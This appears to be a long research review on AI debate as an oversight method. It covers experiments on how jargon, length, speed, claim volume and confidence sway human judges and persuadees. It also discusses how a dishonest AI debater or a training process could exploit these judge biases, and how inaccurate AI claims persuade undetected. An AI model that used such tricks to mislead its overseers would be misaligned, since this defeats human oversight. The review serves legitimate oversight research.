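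If careless writing can help expose a false argument, judges lose that clue with an AI whose wrong answers are as well written as its right ones. The loss would matter most in consultancy, where the judge hears from only one adviser. In a debate between two copies of the same model, both sides are equally polished, so polish can't favour either, though the judge still loses the clue. Debaters can also try to stand out in other ways, such as arguing at greater length or in more technical language.

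If technical language persuades judges, it probably does so by making the speaker sound like an expert. Fluency wouldn't explain the effect, since jargon usually makes text harder to read.

### The same feature on either side

Liu and colleagues tested length, jargon and two other features in debates about four short detective stories, none involving a serious crime. In one, a diamond necklace goes missing at a party, and in another a school's star quarterback disappears. An honest debater accused the real culprit, while a dishonest debater accused the innocent character whom readers of the original story had found most suspicious.

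Each debater gave three speeches, first presenting facts that helped its case, then making its accusation, and finally answering its opponent. Both had read the story and were told not to invent evidence. The judges saw only the debate. They had to open the six speeches in order, and a timer kept them from skipping ahead. Of the 400 people who finished, the researchers excluded 29 for reading implausibly fast and two for failing a question about what happened in the story.

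For each story, the researchers made one debate with none of the four features. They then had a language model rewrite one side's accusation and reply to include one feature, making two versions for each feature on each side. That gave 17 debates per story (1 + 4 × 2 × 2), or 68 in all, and each person judged one.

Giving the same feature to each side in turn separates the effect of style from the effect of being right. If only dishonest debaters had used jargon and judges had often believed them, either the jargon or a more convincing false case could have been the reason. Liu and colleagues could compare debates with the same culprit and much the same evidence, where only the side using jargon changed. The project's web page, *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, describes the test as moving an "advantage" across the debate to see whether the winner changes. Judges who ignored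 style would choose each suspect just as often whichever side had the feature.

The side that spoke first won 67% of verdicts when it had the feature and 50% when its opponent had it. Liu and colleagues report half of this 17-point difference as the average effect, a shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the feature (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). In an otherwise even debate, that shift would give the side with the feature about 59 verdicts in 100 instead of 50.

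The figure comes from a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes:

logit P(first speaker wins) = *α* + *βX*

Here *X* is 1 if the first speaker had the feature, −1 if the second speaker had it, and 0 in a plain debate. The number *α* captures how often judges chose the first speaker in general, and *β* captures the pull of the feature. If *σ* is the function that turns log-odds back into a probability, the average shift is

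Δ = ½[*σ*(*α* + *β*) − *σ*(*α* − *β*)]

The estimates were *α* = 0.448 and *β* = 0.366. With these values, the first speaker has a 69.3% chance of winning when their own argument has the feature and a 52.0% chance when their opponent's does. Half the difference is about 8.6 points.

| Feature | What the altered side did | Shift towards it, in points (95% interval) | Judges who named the altered side | Judges who named both side and feature |
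|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Built its case around the facts it had opened with | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) | 32% | 8% |
| Fallacies | Relied on a flawed form of reasoning, such as a false choice | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) | 24% | 8% |
| Jargon | Used legal, forensic or professional-sounding terms | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) | 28% | 8% |
| Length | Used more words and gave an extra supporting reason | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) | 35% | 21% |

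All four estimates favour the altered side, but none is statistically significant alone, because only 72 to 76 people judged each feature. The features also showed no sign of differing in strength. The experiment is reasonable evidence that features like these can sway verdicts, but it can't show that jargon in particular does.

Length came closest to significance, but the longer side also offered an extra reason, and judges may have preferred that reason, not the additional words. Project Debater's ratings had a similar problem because its longest debates tended to be on topics where it also had better material.

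Unlike the other three features, fallacies are flaws in an argument's logic, so a good judge should count them against the side that uses them. The estimated effect is in that side's favor, but it is too imprecise to show that fallacies helped.

The plain debates don't fit the model very well. The first speaker won 71% of verdicts in those debates, slightly more than the 67% it won with a feature. Giving the first speaker a feature therefore had no visible benefit, while giving the second speaker one seemed to help a lot. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so the 71% could easily be ten points too high. The comparison between the two altered conditions is more reliable because it has about four times as many judges.

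### Style and accuracy

The features didn't reduce judge accuracy overall. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that judges were right just over 51% of the time in both plain and altered debates. The features helped honest debaters as well as dishonest ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Outside an experiment, the two sides may not use polished or technical wording equally. If dishonest debaters rely on it more, judges' accuracy will fall. If both sides use it equally, its effects on the verdict may cancel out, but training could still reward each debater for learning the style.

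With an accuracy of 51%, these judges also did barely better than a coin toss. A judge who can't tell from the evidence which side is right has little but presentation to go on, so style may matter less in debates where the evidence is clearer. The judges could have earned a bonus for naming the culprit, so lack of incentive is probably not the whole explanation.

### Speaking first, or an easier story?

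Liu and colleagues also report a large advantage for the side that speaks first. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

However, each story had a fixed speaking order. The honest debater spoke first in the stories about the quarterback and the necklace, and second in those about a missing briefcase and a stolen school trophy. The 63% and 41% therefore come from different stories as well as different speaking orders. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% for the quarterback, 66% for the necklace, 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase. This pattern could come from an advantage to speaking first, or from the first two stories being easier to judge than the other two.

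Difficulty may not explain everything. Six language models also judged the plain debates, and they gave more correct verdicts on the briefcase and trophy stories (8 out of 12) than on the other two (5 out of 12). But AI judges may find different stories hard. A better test would run every debate in both orders. The main result doesn't have this problem, because Liu and colleagues put each feature on both sides of every story.

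### Few judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, the judges said whether they had noticed bias in either side's arguments, meaning style or reasoning that might distort a judge's decision. In the altered debates, 55% reported some bias, but so did 49% in the plain debates, so most of these reports are weak evidence about the features themselves. Only 30% of judges in the altered debates correctly named the altered side, and 11% also identified the feature.

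Judges who correctly identified the biased side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Spotting a trick may have helped them resist it. But judges were asked about bias only after giving their verdict, and those who had already rejected a side may have been quicker to call it biased.

These judges were also no more accurate than the rest, at 52% against 51%. The altered side was the honest one half the time, and in those cases a judge who marked it down for its style was rejecting the right answer. Being suspicious of jargon or length won't help much unless the judge can also assess the argument itself.

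It is hard to tell from a single verdict whether style influenced the judge, as in the necklace story. The thief had left heel marks in the carpet, while the innocent suspect had a baggy suit with large pockets. One judge chose the case against the innocent suspect, calling it "more persuasive" because the pockets gave him a better opportunity. That argument was also the longer one, but the judge didn't mention its length and may have found the pockets convincing even if the argument had been shorter.

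People who had judged or taken part in debates were no more accurate than others, and judges familiar with the particular bias chose the altered side just as often as those who weren't. Judges who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% of those who knew them little, though that difference was only just significant. The 107 most confident judges were right less than half the time. More confident judges were also somewhat more likely to choose the altered side, but the evidence for this was borderline.

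### How far the result carries

The 8.6-point shift probably overstates the effect of ordinary jargon or padding, because people saw only debates in which the feature had already swayed an AI judge. Before recruiting human judges, Liu and colleagues tested each altered debate on the six language models. They kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side, compared with its verdict on the plain debate, and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version.

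This selection makes the experiment a poor guide to everyday writing, but it partly resembles training. An AI system that learns from verdicts would also keep the versions that worked, and it could make many more attempts. Liu and colleagues told their models which features to use, so the experiment doesn't show whether a system would find those features on its own.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's as they were in the plain debate, so the opponent couldn't point out a new fallacy or explain that the jargon added nothing. The design therefore didn't test Liu and colleagues' conclusion that presentation can influence judges even when the other side can respond. A full test would let the opponent read the altered speech before replying.

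Technical terms were mostly decoration in these stories, but in a scientific dispute they may be the most precise way to state the evidence. A judge who learned from detective stories to distrust jargon could penalise the better argument. All the judges also worked on the same four stories, so even the main result needs repeating on other material.

An earlier paper by the same group, *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues), proposed studying five biases, including the halo effect, in which a speaker's reputation makes their arguments seem better. The 2026 experiment included only one of the five, anchoring. It also did not test polish, since a language model wrote both sides of every debate. Researchers could test polish by giving one debater clumsy but understandable prose, keeping its evidence and reasoning the same, and then swapping the debaters'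 styles.

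## Do speed and volume win arguments?

In text conversations, AI systems now change people's minds more than champion debaters do, and much of their lead seems to come from how much information they deliver. But that research studied the people being persuaded. Whether speed or volume also sways third-party judges is mostly untested.

"Speed" can mean the pace at which someone talks, the delay before they reply, or throughput, the amount of text they produce in a given time. These don't always go together. For example, someone may wait a minute before replying and then send a whole page.

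### Fast talkers

Psychologists have studied the pace of speech for decades, mostly by playing people a recording of one speaker with no opponent. Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages*, review this work and find that the results conflict badly. In many experiments fast talkers seemed more credible, confident or knowledgeable, and in several they were also more persuasive. In others, speed gave no advantage or backfired. *Talking fast and changing attitudes*, which controlled for several flaws in earlier work, did not support the simple explanation that speed persuades by making a speaker more credible. PsyBlog's *Talking Fast May Be A Sign Of Intelligence And Has Other Advantages* (2022) mentions that speed could backfire because listeners who can't keep up may miss the argument altogether.

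The effect of speed may depend on whether listeners want to hear the message. *How To Speak Persuasively* (2011) describes a 1991 experiment in which Stephen Smith and David Shaffer tried to persuade American students to support or oppose keeping the legal drinking age at 21. Most students disliked the age limit. When the message defended it, fast speech persuaded them most and slow speech least. When the message opposed it, the order reversed.

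Both results make sense if fast speech leaves people less time to think, so that hostile listeners come up with fewer objections and friendly ones add fewer reasons of their own. If so, speed should also help bad arguments and hurt good ones, because listeners who aren't thinking can't tell them apart. Smith and Shaffer (1995) tested this in *Speed of Speech and Persuasion* by playing strong and weak arguments at 180 or 220 words a minute. Listeners distinguished less between strong and weak arguments when the speech was fast.

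Guyer and colleagues tested a wider range of speeds in six experiments with 3,958 people. In one, 332 Canadian students heard a proposal to cut tuition fees for students who worked part-time for their university. The strong version cited smaller classes and support from student groups, while the weak version cited a prettier campus and less leisure time. Software changed the speaker's pace without changing her pitch. The strong version was always more persuasive, but its advantage was smallest at 113 words a minute, largest at 148, and smaller again at 192 and 197.

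The six experiments together show the same curve, although the statistical support is modest (*p* = 0.03). Listeners also reported more trouble following the message once the pace rose above normal, which fits the idea that they had less time to think. This would be a serious problem for a judge, whose job is to tell strong arguments from weak ones. Judges who read a transcript can set their own pace, but they may have the same trouble if they get more text than they have time to consider.

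### A pause before the answer

People also draw conclusions from how long an answer takes. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants. In the first two, participants imagined working in university admissions or sales and consulting either a colleague or an algorithm. They were told how quickly each prediction had arrived, for example "immediately" or "after a long pause", and rated how accurate they thought it was.

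Participants judged slow predictions to be less accurate than fast ones when an algorithm made them, but more accurate when a person did. They took a delay as a sign of effort in both cases, but they thought prediction was hard for people and easy for algorithms, so they gave only the person credit for the effort. The differences were small, between 0.11 and 0.25 standard deviations. The participants took advice from a single source, which makes them more like the judge in consultancy than the judge of a debate.

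With chatbots, a short delay can help. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people use a chatbot for writing and advice tasks, with answers that began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did. Many took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating, though some who had long waits became frustrated or doubted the system's reliability. People may think advice and writing are harder for a machine than a sales forecast, which would reconcile this result with Efendić and colleagues' explanation.

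The participants most like third-party judges were visitors to compar:IA, a French government website where people type a question, see answers from two anonymous AI models side by side, and vote for one. Like judges, they chose between two sides, but the models didn't argue with each other. To save money, the site sometimes replaced a fresh answer with a stored one that the same model had given to the same question. Fresh answers appeared as the model wrote them, while stored ones usually appeared in full within about a second.

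Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found 265 texts that had received votes both when they appeared gradually on screen and when they appeared all at once. Leaving out ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters also called it incomplete, superficial or incorrect more often when it appeared all at once, although the words were identical. The difference in win rates is much larger than the 8.6-point shift that Liu and colleagues found for jargon, length and similar features.

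Delay probably doesn't explain the penalty for answers that appear in one block. Among answers that appeared gradually, those that took longer than usual for their length did not win detectably more or less often. Text in one block may look like less work, or may just be harder to read, and Chen and colleagues can't separate these explanations. The penalty was about half as large when both answers appeared at once, judging by how many thumbs-up they received. A judge who reads a finished debate sees both sides' speeches in the same form, so this cue shouldn't favour either side, but it could matter in a live debate between a person and an AI.

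### Champions against chatbots

The best evidence on speed and volume comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June 2026 and later revised. It reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. In the three experiments on opinions, each persuadee rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a UK policy, such as keeping the monarchy or allowing more immigration. They then exchanged messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a persuader who argued for the policy, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

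All 56 elite human debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1).

| Human persuaders | Attitude shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
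|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could easily be chance. No individual debater or crowd worker had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

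The AI was also better at persuading people to donate. In the fourth experiment, persuadees could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 6 pence and the AI raised it by about 17 pence.

### Slowing the AI down

In the first experiment, the elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second. To find out whether speed and length explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues added a throttled version of the AI to the second experiment. It waited about 92 seconds before each reply and aimed for an average of 51 words. The models did not follow the word limit closely, so the researchers adjusted the target each day to bring the overall average close to the debaters'.

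The unthrottled AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The throttled AI tied with them (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations with the throttled AI had about as many turns as those with the unthrottled AI, averaging 6.4 and 6.5 respectively. But at these averages, a throttled AI would write only about 330 words per conversation, compared with about 1,900 for an unthrottled one.

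This is good evidence that throughput matters, but the throttled AI was both slower and briefer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of delay. Persuadees also rated the throttled AI 7.5 points more human, and a long reply that arrives instantly does strongly suggest that no person wrote it. Seeming more human could matter too, because Tomaino found that people argue less with a partner they believe is an AI.

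Length is the more likely explanation. Throttling lowered persuadees' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by only about half as much. An earlier experiment with more than 42,000 people, described by Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also suggests that content matters. AI models in that experiment were more persuasive when they included more facts in their answers, while tailoring the answers to the individual made little difference. Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that a faster reply does little by itself. Researchers could settle the matter by testing long replies with a delay and short replies without one.

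The chat software may also have exaggerated the human disadvantage. Persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while waiting for the other person's reply. In many real settings, a campaigner could do both.

### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came mainly from claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. They used an automated system to pick out claims and check them by searching the web. The unthrottled AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the throttled AI about 12.

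They then compared the average number of claims with the average attitude shift for each group of human persuaders and each version of the AI. A line fitted to the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between these groups (R² = 0.89). On this line, going from 5 claims to 10 was associated with the same increase in persuasion as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for claim density, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between human and AI persuaders.

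An R² of 0.89 is less impressive here because it describes averages for a small number of groups, which usually line up more neatly than individual conversations do. Persuaders were not randomly assigned to make more or fewer claims, and those who made more claims also tended to write more overall. Some other benefit of a long answer, such as covering more of the persuadee's concerns, could produce the same pattern.

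The tie between the throttled AI and the coached debaters also fits the claim-density explanation poorly. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five. The throttled AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive. If the trend from the uncoached debaters (3 claims and 8.3 points) to the unthrottled AI (37 claims and 12.9 points) held exactly, the throttled AI should have led by about 1.8 points, just outside the range the data allow. Skilled debaters may persuade more with each claim, or the number of claims may be only a rough measure of what persuaded people.

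Accuracy seems to have made little difference to persuadees. When Hackenburg and colleagues counted only accurate claims, the R² fell to 0.75, probably because inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Persuadees also felt they had learned just as much when claims were inaccurate. The correlation between the number of inaccurate claims and persuadees' sense of being lied to was only 0.05. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, but persuadees apparently couldn't tell.

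### Months later

In September 2026 the researchers surveyed the persuadees again, typically ten months after the conversations with debaters and five months after those with canvassers. The AI's effect on opinions had shrunk substantially but was still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect was not. The AI's lead was therefore much smaller than at first. The AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable.

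This follow-up is some evidence against the idea that volume works like fast speech, by leaving people too little time to object. Psychologists generally expect opinions formed without much thought to fade sooner, but the AI's effect faded proportionally no more than the human persuaders' did. However, the human effects had become too small for a precise comparison.

The decay is little help to AI oversight, because a judge gives a verdict soon after reading the arguments, and a developer could use that verdict for training long before the judge reconsidered it.

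### When someone can answer back

In a debate, unlike in these conversations, an opponent who knows the subject could point out which of the AI's 37 claims are false. This could help a great deal, since the people being persuaded rarely seemed to notice false claims on their own. But the opponent would have to find the false claims, explain what is wrong with them, and still have room to make their own case.

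The persuasion experiments may resemble judging more than ordinary life in another respect, because their participants, like the judges of a debate, have agreed to read the arguments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the experiments make persuasion unusually easy because participants have agreed to pay attention to long, dense conversations. He contrasts this with a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that sent voters text messages from AI chatbots. Voters could ignore the messages, and only 1.7% replied.

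When both debaters are AI systems, neither has the advantage in speed and volume that the AI had over human debaters, but the judge still works at human speed. An AI can start a 294-word reply in under a second, but most adults need more than a minute to read it. If a judge took two minutes to check each claim, 37 claims would take an hour and a quarter. A judge who can't spend that long will have to take some claims on trust or rely on the opposing debater to identify which ones matter.

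The evidence from people who compare two sides is thin. On compar:IA, an answer twice as long as its rival won roughly ten percentage points more often, but longer answers may also have been better. The same doubt applies to Liu and colleagues' result for length. In de Wynter and Yuan's debates, the AI got higher marks for individual arguments but didn't win more often, so judges may not choose a winner by adding up those marks.

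### Twenty-four arguments in eight minutes

Some human judges come close to adding up the points each side makes. In American policy debate, a competition for school and university teams, many speakers talk at 300 words a minute or more, about twice the pace of conversation. They do this to fit in more arguments, partly because judges commonly treat an argument that the other side fails to answer, which debaters call a "dropped" argument, as conceded.

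Suppose each side has eight minutes, and an argument takes 100 words to make but 150 to answer, because the answer has to explain what is wrong with the argument.

| Invented debate | Arguments made | Arguments answered | Arguments dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both speakers at 150 words a minute | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Both speakers at 300 words a minute | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| First speaker at 300, second at 150 | 24 | 8 | 16 |

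If only the first speaker talks fast, two-thirds of the arguments go unanswered. A human debating an AI with no limit on its output would be in a similar position to the slower speaker. If both speakers talk fast, the number of unanswered arguments doubles but their share stays at one-third, because the share depends only on how much longer it takes to answer an argument than to make it. Two equally fast AI debaters would therefore still leave arguments unanswered whenever a false claim takes more words to refute than to make.

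How much this reduces the judge's accuracy depends on how the judge treats dropped arguments. Suppose the first speaker is dishonest and all 24 arguments are bad. A judge who counts every dropped argument as true will credit the first speaker with eight good points in the second debate, even though the opponent refuted all 16 arguments they had time to address. A judge who gives unanswered arguments no automatic credit may notice those 16 refutations and start to doubt the other eight. But an honest speaker's true arguments may also go unanswered, and a judge who ignores them will lose good evidence.

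If each of the 24 arguments depends on the one before, the opponent can defeat the case by refuting just one, much as Bob does in Irving and colleagues' prime-counting example. Volume is a bigger threat when a debater offers many separate reasons and the judge counts each one in that side's favour.

None of these experiments, and apparently no other published experiment, tested whether a debater who makes more claims wins more verdicts from third-party judges when an opponent can reply, whether the extra claims make judges less accurate, or whether untrained judges treat an unanswered claim as true. A suitable test would use questions with known answers and vary whether each debater, honest or dishonest, makes 12 claims or 37, while keeping the evidence for the main point the same. It would also vary how much room the opponent has to reply, because a judge might cope well with 37 claims if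 the opponent can answer most of them but badly if the opponent can answer only five.

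## Do judges trust the more confident side?

People usually trust the more confident of two sources until they see it make a mistake. Psychologists have shown this with fictional financial advisers and courtroom witnesses, and some participants chose between opposing accounts, much as a judge does. The evidence on AI is less direct because it comes mostly from people who read a single AI answer or were being persuaded themselves. Liu and colleagues tested four features in their detective-story debates, but confidence was not one of them.

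### The confidence heuristic

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who each estimated the chance that stocks would rise. One adviser gave moderate estimates that fitted the results reasonably well, while the other gave estimates that were more extreme than the results justified. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the extreme adviser. An adviser's confidence also affected how knowledgeable the students thought the adviser was and, in the third experiment, how many forecasts they thought the adviser had got right. Price and Stone call this reliance on confidence the confidence heuristic.

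Trusting the more confident side can be reasonable. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* that when advisers express the confidence they feel, it often correlates with accuracy, though sometimes only weakly. Relying on confidence doesn't work when an adviser sounds sure of everything.

A speaker is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 70% of the things they say with 70% confidence are true. Suppose two advisers each make ten stock forecasts and get seven right, but one claims 70% confidence every time and the other claims 95%. On Michael and colleagues' logarithmic score, ignoring the number of rounds, the first adviser averages −0.88 and the second −1.35. Always saying 50%, which amounts to making no forecast, scores −1, so the second adviser's three confident mistakes make their forecasts worse than none. A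 client who never checks the results can't see this and will probably prefer the second adviser.

Confidence shows which forecasts to believe only if it is higher for the correct ones, a property called discrimination. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this, since the first adviser says 70% both when right and when wrong. A judge choosing between two debaters needs discrimination most.

### When a confident witness is wrong

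*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) tested what happens when the audience sees a witness make a mistake. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the paper's two experiments. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain. In half the versions, the witness also wrongly said that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

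Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when they saw no error, but less credible when they saw the error. A prosecution witness who made the error but had admitted uncertainty was as likely to bring a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made no error.

The first experiment had about 12 students per version, so it is weak evidence on its own, but a second experiment with 103 participants found the same pattern in a setting closer to debate. Participants read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one, and at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, participants found the uncertain witness more credible.

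In two further experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) again had people choose between opposing witnesses to a car accident. People's choices depended on whether the witnesses had been well calibrated, meaning confident when they were right and unsure when they were wrong. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed. Judging calibration may take more thought than noticing who sounds sure. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults marked down badly calibrated informants, but children aged five and six did not.

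The mistake that hurt the confident witness's credibility in the 2007 experiment was unrelated to the accident. If judges of debates react the same way, an honest debater could discredit a liar by exposing one confident falsehood, even a minor one. But a dishonest debater could do the same to an honest opponent who was sure about everything and got one trivial detail wrong.

### Someone has to find the error

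Participants in the witness experiments learned about the mistakes without having to look for them. Sah and colleagues tested what happens when mistakes are harder to discover. In their first experiment, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs of their head and shoulders. An adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, then gave a ten-pound range and a level of confidence. The adviser's confidence averaged 95% in some groups and 30% in others, and the adviser was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them. Participants learned the true weight each time, and they rated the confident but inaccurate adviser low on credibility.

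In the second experiment, feedback on the adviser's accuracy was either unavailable or costly. Confident advisers then kept their influence whether or not they were right. The more confident the adviser was, the less interested people were in buying information about the adviser's record.

These participants each heard from one adviser, as a judge does in consultancy. In that setting, people believe a confident adviser more and check the advice less. Debate should remove the second advantage, because an opponent has a reason to look for mistakes even if the judge doesn't.

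However, Sah and colleagues showed participants the true weight, whereas an opponent in a debate can only claim that the other side is wrong. Judges can penalise misplaced confidence only if they recognise the error. When they can't, as in the Tangier debate, they hear the objection as another confident claim.

### What people read into an AI's answer

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which researchers can read out but users don't normally see. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared these probabilities with the estimates of participants, who read a question with a model's answer and explanation and then judged how likely the answer was to be correct. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o, which answered trivia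 questions.

The researchers measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but people's confidence scored only 0.59 or 0.60. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

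People also overestimated how often the models answered the multiple-choice questions correctly. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about. The models got only about half right, which would surprise anyone used to a more reliable chatbot. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so much worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones, because both were scored on the same questions.

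In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations in which the model said it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The explanations came in three lengths. The shortest was a single sentence stating the answer and how sure the model was, and the longest was a paragraph of about 60 to 115 words. People's confidence closely tracked how sure the model said it was. It also rose with length, but longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentences.

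Each question appeared about equally often with each wording, so the wording carried no information about whether the answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Although this was a reanalysis rather than a new experiment, it suggests that people can make good use of an AI's expressions of uncertainty when these match its internal confidence.

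Misplaced hedges can do harm. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedging made people less likely to accept the AI's answers but did not make their decisions more accurate. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result, in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones.

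Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with an indicator of confidence or sources. The indicators slightly affected people's impressions at first, but had no effect once people learned whether the answer was correct. This fits Sah and colleagues' finding that confidence matters most when the truth is hard to check. The experiment didn't reproduce the extra penalty that Tenney and colleagues found for confident mistakes, although people interviewed for Warren and colleagues' project expected to react strongly to them. One said a confident wrong answer would make them "very mad" and that they would probably stop using AI.

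The eight people interviewed also disagreed about what an AI's confidence means. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One assumed that a very confident system had already checked its answer, so the user didn't need to. The same habit of taking confidence as a reason not to check made Sah and colleagues' participants less interested in an adviser's record.

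An AI's certainty can also affect how sure people are of their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)*, people who received AI advice rated their confidence in their decisions roughly 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. Whether the advice was correct made a difference of only about 0.14 points.

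### Do words of certainty explain AI persuasion?

If people trust confident sources, AI systems may be persuasive partly because they sound so sure. Two large studies of persuadees disagree about this.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025, often cited as Schoenegger et al.) ran a quiz with two possible answers to each question. They are a different group from the one behind the detective-story debates. Some quiz takers chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others with a person who earned a bonus for persuading them. On each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer.

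| | With Claude | With a human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer, overall | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

The researchers then counted three kinds of words in the chats: hedges such as "maybe", boosters such as "deeply", and maximizers such as "completely". To estimate how much of Claude's lead each kind could explain, they multiplied how much more Claude used it than people did by how strongly its use was associated with agreement. Maximizers accounted for about 1.5 percentage points, or a fifth of the lead. Claude also hedged less than people did, but hedging had no detectable link with agreement.

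Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems used fewer maximizers and boosters than human persuaders in conversations about policy, but also fewer hedges. Adjusting for all three did not reduce the AI systems' persuasive advantage.

Differences between the experiments could explain this. Hackenburg and colleagues used newer models and told them to persuade by providing information, which may leave less need for words like "absolutely". The human persuaders in their study also included expert debaters, while the quiz used ordinary crowd workers, who wrote about 14 words per question compared with Claude's 70.

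The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. When Liu, Salvi and colleagues applied the same method to the number of words, they estimated that length explained 6.5 points of Claude's lead, about four times as much as maximizers. That estimate is very imprecise, ranging from roughly zero to 12 points, but the quiz results are compatible with Hackenburg and colleagues' view that the amount of information accounted for most of the persuasive effect, with words of certainty adding a little.

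Word counts are also a crude measure of confidence. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" sounds completely sure without a maximizer, and "that's absolutely possible" commits the speaker to very little despite having one. DeepSeek v3, which the quiz researchers tested in a follow-up, used more maximizers than Claude but persuaded people less. Neither study varied how confident the AI sounded, so they can't show that confidence caused anyone to agree. An experiment could test this by having the same AI make the same claims in certain and in hedged language.

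The quiz offers some evidence that people trust an AI less after catching it in an error. Some quiz takers remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Their agreement with Claude fell from 72.6% before this happened to 60.5% afterwards. With DeepSeek it fell from 67.0% to 57.4%, but with human persuaders it barely changed. Agreement with human persuaders should also have fallen if the only reason for the drop was that people who know enough to catch an error are harder to persuade in general. These quiz takers knew enough to see that the AI was wrong, but someone overseeing an AI on a very hard question may not.

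### Two debaters who both expect to win

A debater's confidence would help a judge if it dropped when the argument went badly. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested whether AI debaters' confidence drops in this way. Ten models took part in 60 three-round debates on policy motions. After every speech, the models privately estimated their chance of winning.

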